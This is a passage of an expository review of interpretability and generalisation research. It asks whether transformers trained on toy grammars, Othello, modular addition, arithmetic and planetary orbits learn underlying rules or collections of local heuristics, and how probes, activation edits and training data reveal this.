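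More examples help some designs more than others. On a language that includes parity, the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, kept improving as the relevant state became more common, while the transformer stopped improving at an error about ten times as high.

### What a vocabulary of 72 words can show

Qin and colleagues trained their models on sentences generated from a vocabulary of 72 words and a short list of grammatical rules. With a language this small, researchers can change one kind of sentence, keep everything else the same and train 50 models. The results show that the choice of training sentences can determine which rule a transformer learns. Researchers still use these tasks to compare model designs, for example in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025).

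There is no evidence that 50 syntax trees would be enough for English, where sentences vary in many more ways. Ordinary text also contains sentences that contradict the linear rule, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", which give a large language model direct evidence for choosing between the two rules. Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks at once.

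In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment to natural text. They removed deeply nested sentences from Wikipedia, along with all the sentences they could identify that had another noun between subject and verb. They then trained GPT-2-type models in two stages of 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) each. The first stage used text in one of four languages, with or without such sentences. The second always used English text without them. The table shows how often the models preferred the correct English verb form in the main test, where guessing gives 50%.

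| First language | Without the sentences | With the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Without these sentences, the models did little better than chance, even after training on tens of millions of tokens of natural text. Including them in the first stage helped, but much less than centre-embedded copies did in the toy task. The gain may have been smaller partly because Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the transformer's layers during the second stage. The results are averages over only three seeds, and the differences for Russian and Japanese are very small.

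The benefit also depended on shared vocabulary. When the researchers gave every word in the second stage a new code, so that the two stages had no tokens in common, the gain from English to English fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.8. Keeping 1,000 tokens in common restored the gain. In the toy question task, the copies and the questions use the same 72 words, which may be one reason the copies affected the questions so strongly.

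## What is found inside models trained on broad data

Ahuja and colleagues could obtain either grammar rule from a single network by switching off some of its attention heads, so a model's answers aren't always enough to determine what it has learned. The Othello model trained on random games almost never makes an illegal move, even after detours, but it could be using either a procedure for working out the board or a large collection of local shortcuts. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations and test what happens when they change them.

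### Reading the board and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can only read information the model already holds in a simple form. A two-layer probe can combine activations first, so it may compute something the model never did. Li and colleagues used both on their Othello models to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the share of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

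| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe did hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its success on the trained networks depends on something they learned, not just on the probe's computing power. Even the tournament model contains a rough representation of the board. The probe gets about six of the 64 squares wrong on that model, compared with about one on the random-game model. This difference, like the difference in the models' illegal moves, may partly reflect the random-game model's much larger training set.

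A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as seems to happen in the last layer of the chess models. To test whether the Othello model uses the board information that the probe finds, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. The next layer sometimes restored the true colour, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. They then compared the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed. They found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

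They repeated the test on boards that no legal game can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the step from board to legal moves works far outside the training data. A general rule would explain this, but so would many small pattern detectors, because even an impossible board consists of ordinary lines of discs.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to see which squares affected the model's predicted move. In the random-game model, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the tournament model, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

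### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can read the board from the random-game model's activations, although the earlier linear probe's failure had suggested that the board was stored in a more complicated form. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so the activations that represent it switch each turn, and a linear probe with fixed weights cannot read its colour. Training linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead raised accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

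Changing a disc's owner also became simpler. Adding one fixed vector per layer to the activations was enough, and it reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. This is more convincing than the earlier results because an editing method this simple is less likely to be what produces the right moves.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the model has more than one way to choose a move. They compared the layer at which the model's representation of the whole board first became correct with the layer at which its legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the moves in these positions, which suggests that both methods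 operate together.

These results don't show how the model works out the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that it can't update the board move by move, because a full game has about 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. It must therefore combine information from many moves at once. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a model with a single layer.

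### A board built from local rules

In 2024, researchers studied individual neurons in the random-game model to find out how it does this. A neuron here is one unit in the small network that follows attention in each layer. One neuron uses the squares A4, B4, C4 and D4, which lie in a line from the edge of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this neuron responds if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then shifts the internal board towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4, meaning that these discs belong to the player who has just moved.

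Suppose White has just played A4 and Black is next. This table compares two possible positions.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Correct board for Black afterwards | The neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, white | theirs, theirs, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs |
| black, black, empty | mine, mine, empty | theirs, theirs, theirs |

In the top position, the move traps the two black discs and turns them white, so the neuron's output is correct. In the other position, the move is legal only because it traps discs in a different direction, and the neuron's output is wrong for all three squares. The researchers found that the model took longer to work out the board in such cases but corrected the mistake in later layers. The neuron doesn't apply its rule to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, so the model has to learn those cases separately.

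They found that the work of choosing moves is similarly divided among neurons. Othello has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. For about three quarters of these, they found a neuron in the later layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly, though it may also respond to other patterns that allow the same move. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps predict legal moves because corner and edge squares are more likely to be legal late in the game.

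The interim report's best guess is that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, but its findings don't rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale by fitting a short decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether E2 holds one of the player's own discs. In layer 5, these trees explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees left the model's accuracy high, while removing those neurons caused a sharp drop, so the model relies on local rules of this kind for much of its accuracy.

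But these neurons don't fully account for the model's predictions of legal moves. In another test, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, this reduced the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% of cases when a different pattern made the same move legal. They conclude that the model must have other ways of predicting the move that their trees miss.

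The share of a model that looks like simple rules also depends on how researchers divide the model up. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a model that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Zhang first separated each layer's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Simple rules described 58.1% of these features almost perfectly in the earliest layer, but only 1.8% in layer 5. Singh and colleagues found the most rule-like neurons in later layers, but they used a looser standard. In Zhang's model, 13% to 20% of the features depended on something missing from Zhang's list of board properties, so a low percentage doesn't prove that a layer lacks rules.

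### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition provides a clear example of a trained network learning an algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of all sums modulo 113 and worked out how it solved the remaining sums.

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, each step is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

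cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 7 + 8, the results are:

(−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

(−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 on the clock, and 15 modulo 12 is 3. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn returns to the same angle.

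The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. In this example, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a single circle would barely separate them from the right answer. The network therefore adds up scores from several circles with different step sizes. If the clock example also used a circle with steps of 150°, the right answer would score 2 and the next best would score 1. The network for sums modulo 113 used five circles. Removing their contribution destroyed its performance, while removing everything else did no harm.

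The circuit developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums, well before its accuracy on new sums rose. In grokking, accuracy can therefore improve suddenly even though the network has been changing gradually.

Even for this task, networks don't all learn the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 7 and 8, the midpoint's direction is 225°, and doubling this gives 450°, or 90°. But 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. These networks need other circles to cover such pairs. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned from the same training data.

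Both methods use the same few operations for every sum, unlike the Othello neuron, which works on only one line of the board. But Nanda, Chan and colleagues found their circuit in a network trained on a random sample of the whole table. When Hu and colleagues left a square of the table modulo 59 out of the training data, their networks failed inside it, so a network won't necessarily learn a neat algorithm just because the task has one.

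### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for an arithmetic algorithm in four open language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems that the models answered correctly. For Llama 3 8B, operands and answers went up to 1,000. The model represents each of these numbers as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once.

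About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of them respond to a simple pattern by adding a little to the scores of certain answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron favours answers between 150 and 180. If a second favoured answers ending in 8 and a third favoured answers below 165, only the correct answer, 158, would fit all three.

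Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, although a match required only 60% overlap between the problems that fit the pattern and those that activated the neuron. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still solved most of these problems because other heuristics also contributed to the right answer.

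The problems the model got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer tended to be weaker. A collection of heuristics can therefore fail on a problem even when there is no obvious shortage of heuristics that apply to it.

These models learned from ordinary text, and nobody controlled which sums it contained. The study shows that heuristics can produce good arithmetic, but not whether broader coverage of sums would have led to a different method. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models might work differently if they split numbers into single digits.

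*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the copied activations already favour the right answer, but it does show that the models use the same final steps for different formats.

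*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other finds its last digit, partly with features that work like entries in a lookup table. One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths can give the exact sum, because if the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number within that range has the right last digit.

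*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder task, adding three ten-digit numbers, in the 2025 model Qwen3-4B. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute each carry before writing the lower digits. The paper proposes that it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units to 11, which contribute 1.4 and 0.11 to the hundreds column. The total, 1.51, rounds down to a carry of 1. The model's errors were most common when this total was close to a whole number, where a small error in the estimate can change the carry.

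This could explain why long carries are so hard. In 5555555555 + 4444444448, the quantity for the leading digit is 1.000000003. If the last digit were 4 instead of 8, it would be 0.999999999, with no carry. A model that rounds an estimate would need to be accurate to about nine decimal places to tell these sums apart, whereas a digit-by-digit procedure would only need to pass on the carry. Using probes, Wen and colleagues could often read the right digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one.

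Other researchers describe the arithmetic in language models as an algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions, and cites Kantamneni and Tegmark's (2025) proposal that language models place numbers on spirals and add them with a version of the clock method. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), nobody has yet combined these findings with the evidence for heuristic neurons into a single account. The two may be compatible, because a neuron that favours answers with a certain remainder could be part of a clock circuit.

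### One board for several games

If a model's heuristics were tied to particular sequences of moves, training it on two games with different rules should produce two separate sets of heuristics. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training models on pairs of Othello variants, with 20 million random games of each variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, a player can move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

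The models represented the board in much the same way for both games. Board edits made with a probe trained on normal Othello worked almost as well in either rule variant as edits made with a probe trained on that variant. With scrambled names, the two sets of activations looked unrelated at first, but a single rotation made them match almost perfectly. The internal board therefore doesn't depend on the particular tokens in the sequence. This makes it less likely that the models only match familiar sequences, but they could still use many local rules to fill in the shared board.

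The same sequence of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. Such sequences are common in normal Othello and the variant that flips fewer discs, and the model kept track of both possible boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a few components in layers 4 and 5. They could change these components to make the model favour either game's moves before the sequence was enough to tell which game was being played.

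Ambiguous sequences are much rarer with the variant in which discs disappear. Of the 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in normal Othello after ten moves, and at most one after more than twelve. On long sequences that were legal in both games, a probe for the variant's board was about 67% accurate, compared with 99% for the normal board. The model in effect treated these sequences as normal Othello, even though it could track the variant's board in ordinary games of that variant.

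This was the best way to predict the next move, because such a sequence almost certainly comes from normal Othello. But it shows that a model can represent the board well internally for most of its training data and poorly for a combination that the data almost never contain. The results come from one model design and one seed.

### When many heuristics amount to a rule

A collection of heuristics counts as a rule if it gives the right answer in every state, as a complete table of steps does for the six-junction town. This is easier to achieve in one part of the Othello task than in the other.

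When the Othello board is known, a move is legal exactly when at least one of 15 to 18 patterns is present around its square. A model that detected every pattern perfectly would have fully learned this part of the rules, even if it used a different neuron for each one. A hand-written Othello program might also check every direction from every square, though it would reuse the same few lines of code.

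Working out the board from the moves is harder because local rules can conflict, as the A4 neuron shows. When they do, the model depends on other neurons to correct the mistake. Training can't cover every case because there are far too many combinations of moves. The random-game model's record is nearly perfect, so these corrections almost always work in the positions tested. But it still occasionally makes an illegal move, which an exact procedure would never do.

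A model can produce exact results even if each of its parts is imperfect. In the midpoint method for modular addition, each circle fails for some pairs of numbers, but the other circles can correct those errors. If the addition table is small, researchers can check every sum to see whether all the errors are corrected. Othello has too many games to check this way, so a high score on random games can't show whether a model is right in every game.

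Researchers could instead use the heuristics to predict where the model will fail. They could build a copy of the model from the decision trees, search for legal games in which the copy gets the board wrong, and test the original on those games. If the original made errors in the same places, its heuristics would explain its failures and would not amount to a rule. If it were right anyway, it would have to contain something the trees did not capture. An ordinary test set would contain few such games, because the model would have learned to handle the common conflicts during training.

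Another test would show whether the model had learned one general procedure or a separate rule for each place on the board. Researchers could remove every training game in which a move to A4 flips discs along the line towards D4, but keep games with the same kind of flip elsewhere. Only a model with a general procedure should handle the missing flips. Li and colleagues didn't test this when they left out a quarter of the openings, because the same local flips occur in games with other openings. The new test would require retraining, so the model might learn a different method from the original. Even so, it would show whether a model trained on random games needs examples of flips in each part of the board.

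## Cases where broad data was not enough

A transformer can fail to learn a task's rule even when random training data covers the task evenly. In several experiments, models learned the rule only when researchers kept the same data but changed the model or its training target.

### The same random data with a different model

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples a model needs to learn to add a list of numbers modulo *m*. The numbers were uniformly random, and the test lists came from the same distribution as the training lists. When the examples gave only the final answer, a six-layer transformer learned just the easiest cases. Single-layer recurrent networks learned to handle longer lists and larger moduli from far fewer examples.

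Showing the transformer the running totals helped, but how much depended on when it had to produce them. With lists of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, it needed about 2 million examples when it had to give each total as soon as it read the number, but only 1,700 when it could read the whole list before writing out the totals. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that the transformer learned each list length more or less separately, so training on one length did little to improve performance on others and sometimes made it worse.

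*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports a similar effect of the training target. With ordinary training, a 12-layer transformer failed to learn to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer transformer reached 99% accuracy when it was also trained to predict, for each digit of the answer, a running total of the digit products that contribute to it.

Changing the attention step can also be enough. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on random action sequences from five planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, with each action marked as possible or impossible. In four puzzles, the training sequences had up to 50 actions and the test sequences up to 200. A transformer with the original kind of position labels classified over 99% of the training sequences without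 a mistake, but only 24% to 28% of the test sequences. About a quarter of the test sequences were no longer than those in training, so the model must have failed on nearly all the longer ones.

The researchers then removed the position labels and used stick-breaking attention, which favours the most recent relevant action. This suits the puzzles, because whether a block is free depends only on the last action that affected it. Accuracy on the test sequences rose to about 99% or higher with the same training data.

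Núñez-Molina and colleagues tested which facts the standard transformers predicted to be true after each step of short sequences, and used the predictions to work out what each action requires and changes. A planning program using these descriptions solved at least 98% of new problems in every puzzle. The random data had therefore been enough to learn the actions, but the models couldn't apply them over longer sequences. A design with even more built-in structure, which had a separate attention head for each fact, did worse than the stick-breaking model and sometimes failed to fit the training data.

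The extra training objective that Teoh and colleagues used on the Manhattan random walks had a more limited effect. The street map reconstructed from the model's routes still had false streets, but there were fewer of them and most were local.

### Measuring what a model relies on

A model can succeed at its training task and still not use the true states when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues measured this with their inductive bias probe, which retrains a model on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state.

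In the bakery example from the six-junction town, each round starts from the original model and puts the bakeries at different junctions. This table shows invented guesses from four such rounds for three drives that start at junction 1.

| Model organised by | Drive | Ends at | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | East | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Junctions | East, East, West | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
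| Junctions | South | 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Number of directions | East | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Number of directions | East, East, West | 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Number of directions | South | 4 | yes | no | yes | no |

The first measure, R-IB, is the share of cases in which the model makes the same guess for two sequences that lead to the same state. The first model's guesses for the two drives to junction 2 always match, so its R-IB is 1. The second model's guesses match in two rounds out of four, so its R-IB is 0.5.

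The second measure, D-IB, shows whether the model distinguishes states. It is the share of cases in which two sequences that lead to different states get different guesses. Each drive to junction 2 forms such a pair with the drive to junction 4. In the first model, the guesses for these pairs differ in four of eight cases, so D-IB is 0.5. In the second, they differ in two of eight, so it is 0.25.

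With random yes-or-no labels, two different states have the same label half the time, so a model with the right states would score 0.5 on D-IB. A model that always guessed "no" would score 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB, so both measures are needed. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets with 100 examples each and rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

One test uses a line of five positions. Each training sequence is a series of random moves, either a step left, a step right or staying put, that never goes off the end of the line. The 10 million training items cover the 13 legal combinations of position and move very thoroughly, with each combination occurring about 770,000 times.

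The Othello models trained on 20 million games. The table gives each design's scores after training on sequences and, in brackets, its scores without that training. All the designs except the transformer store a state, as recurrent networks do.

| Model | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
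| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

On the line, every model's most probable step was always legal. This is weak evidence of tracking, because a model that always predicted "stay" would do equally well. The transformer scored lowest of the five designs, and all five scored lower as the line got longer.

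In Othello, over 99% of the models' top moves were legal. But the trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at making the same prediction for two move orders that lead to the same board, and it was worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart. All the Othello test positions came from the first ten moves of a game, so the difficulty of tracking a long game can't explain these failures.

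The trained models could still use information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues retrained them to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without the earlier training. The earlier training also improved all five designs' results on two other tasks, comparing black's discs in the two halves of the board and predicting the balance along the edges.

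Random labels are a stricter test, and D-IB may be too strict for Othello. A model that stores the board square by square tends to give similar boards the same guess, which lowers D-IB even if the stored board is correct. But this doesn't explain the transformer's R-IB of 0.70, because if the transformer relied only on the board, two move orders that lead to the same board would always get the same guess.

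### Grouping states by their legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were merging states that allow the same next moves, so they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the Othello transformer, the scores were 0.46 for pairs with the same moves and 0.63 for the others. On the line, where the three middle positions all allow the same steps, they were 0.63 and 0.71. The other four designs also scored lower on pairs with the same moves in both domains.

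An Othello model retrained to output the whole board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. It had therefore recovered the part of the board that mattered for its original task.

Next-item training encourages this grouping because two states with the same legal moves differ only in what can happen later. Even if the model were shown every legal move, as in the chess experiments, both states would still have the same target. But similarity between states may explain part of the difference in scores. Pairs of middle positions on the line are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. The grouping also can't explain everything, since the Othello transformer scored only 0.63 even for boards with different legal moves.

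### Ten million solar systems

The largest experiment in the study used planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens, making 25 passes through the data.

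The model predicted new orbits accurately. Compared with a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers then tested whether the model could easily learn Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its star is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They retrained the model to predict the strength of this force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each. They also gave it the force at two points of every test orbit. Without these values the task would be unfair, because a light planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its path.

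Finally, they used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. They ran the search five times, each time on a different random sample of 1,000 test points.

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

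None of these is Newton's law, and three don't include the distance. When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the task was possible for a learner that used the right state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The results don't quite support this, because all five samples are drawn from the same retrained model's predictions on the same test set. If one formula described those predictions well, the search should have found something similar each time. It found five different formulas, more likely because the predictions follow no simple law.

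The inductive bias probe gave a similar result. With labels calculated from the true positions, velocities and masses, the model often made similar guesses for very different states and different guesses for similar ones. The researchers also trained a new model on ten million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both bodies moved noticeably. This model did no better on the probe, and the search found a force proportional to *m*₁/exp(*r*).

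Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values for each. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. But the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces, and this small test is weak evidence about newer models.

### An ellipse is also a rule

The simulation left out the gravity between planets, so every planet moved on an ellipse. A model could therefore predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing around it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, or by calculating the force and updating the motion step by step. Both methods give the right answer for every star and planet in this domain, so fitting an ellipse is a rule here rather than a heuristic. It fails only in a larger domain, such as one that includes three stars of similar mass attracting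 one another.

The orbit data cover ten million different solar systems but contain no motion for which predictions from forces and predictions from heuristics disagree. More of the same data would not distinguish the two methods. The poor force predictions therefore show only that the model didn't use the forces when it had to learn a new task, not that it predicts orbits by heuristics.

### Too many separate tokens

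Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined why the orbit model had not learned Newton's law, starting with how it represents space. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the model must learn from the data which bins are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' released model, a linear probe of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The vectors captured the rough order of the bins but not their exact positions, so a circle in space became a set of blurred clusters.

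This probe covers only the input vectors. Later layers probably work out positions more precisely, given how accurate the model's predictions are. But *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) also reports that representing continuous data as discrete tokens distorts it. In its tests on a standard model of chaotic motion, representations kept the shape of the data far better with continuous inputs.

To find out how much data a good spatial map requires, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simple waves in one dimension. They varied the number of training tokens, *D*, and the number of bins, *V*, and fitted this formula to the results:

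1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

With 10,000 tokens, the error is about 0.008 for 128 bins and 0.13 for 1,024. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The model needs enough examples of each token, so the number of solar systems alone doesn't measure coverage adequately here.

Too little data per token probably isn't the whole explanation for the orbit model, though. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts an error of about one in ten million, but the measured error was 0.14. The formula comes from much smaller models and simpler motion, so it may not apply at that scale. In larger runs on the same waves, with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the gains from more data also slowed, and reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more.

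### Forces with a short memory, ellipses with a long one

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because nearby points have similar values. But small errors build up when a model uses its own predictions as input, and a simulated planet can fall into its star. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. At every dataset size they tested, models with continuous coordinates and the best level of noise predicted orbits more accurately than the best models with bins. Without noise, continuous models could do worse than binned ones on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

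Even then, the forces didn't appear clearly until Liu and colleagues limited how far back the model could look. Newton's laws predict the next position from the last two, because these show the current motion and the force changes it:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

In their simulation, for example, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards the star, and the time step is 0.2. The last term therefore moves the planet 0.04 closer to the star than it would be if it continued in a straight line.

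The models were given either the last 2 positions or the last 100. The table gives the *R*² of linear probes for the force and for quantities that describe the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

How much of the past the model could see changed which description of the orbit was easiest to read from its activations. Models that saw more of the past predicted orbits more accurately, probably because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than estimating a force from two.

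### Whether locality is the answer

The experiment shows that architecture can determine which of two procedures a model learns when both fit the same data, as the training objective did for the two grammar rules. The evidence that the short-memory model uses Newton's law is weaker. Liu and colleagues could read the force from the model's activations, but they didn't alter the encoded force to see whether the predictions changed. They also didn't run the inductive bias probe or test the model on motion under a different force. It is therefore unknown whether this model would have learned the force law from a few labelled points, the task the original model failed.

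Limiting the model to two positions also gives it much of the answer, because the limit specifies what the state is. Two positions are enough in their simulation because every planet orbits a star of the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies, so a model would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star bends the planet's path. Someone applying this method to an unknown system would have to know in advance how much of the past matters.

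A summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for general readers attributes the solution to a few simple assumptions, not more data or larger models. That conclusion applies to more data of the same kind, but the experiments didn't test more varied motion. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a 2026 commentary on the work, Liu lists more varied tasks as another possible solution. Newton's laws apply to both elliptical orbits and chaotic motion, but fitting ellipses fails when the motion is chaotic. Training a model with a long memory on both kinds of motion would show whether broader data could lead it to learn the forces without limiting how much of the past it sees.

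Liu also considers a hard limit undesirable because tasks such as video generation need information from much earlier. The commentary instead suggests encouraging some attention heads to focus on recent items and others on earlier ones.

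## Behaviour outside the training data: what coverage predicts and what repairs it

Robots often learn from recordings of skilled behaviour, much as the shortest-path models learned from efficient routes. In robotics, "world model" usually means a complete model that predicts the result of a given action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose actions. The planner has to evaluate actions that no expert would take, so a model that is accurate only for expert behaviour can cause it to choose badly.

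### Predicting the expert instead of the action

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can fit expert recordings perfectly while ignoring the action it receives. The six-junction town is a small example of this.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|     |     |
4 --- 5 --- 6
```

Suppose a model receives the current junction, the destination and a direction, and has to predict the next junction. On the usual routes, a driver at junction 4 who is heading for 3 always goes east to 5. The model can therefore learn to predict 5 from the current junction and destination alone. If it does, it will still predict 5 when the planner queries it about a step north, although the right answer is 1.

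In general, let *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the expert chooses *a* in state *s*. The expert's recordings then show this average over actions:

*P*(*s*′ | *s*) = ∫ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) π(*a* | *s*) d*a*

A model can learn *P* in place of *T*. If the results of actions are certain and the expert always takes the same action π(*s*) in a given state, such a model computes

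*D*(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, π(*s*))

The action *a* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so *D* predicts the same result for every action in a given state. It still makes no errors on any recording of the expert, old or new. Its errors can show up only when the action differs from the expert's. If two actions in the same state have different results, *D* must be wrong about at least one of them.

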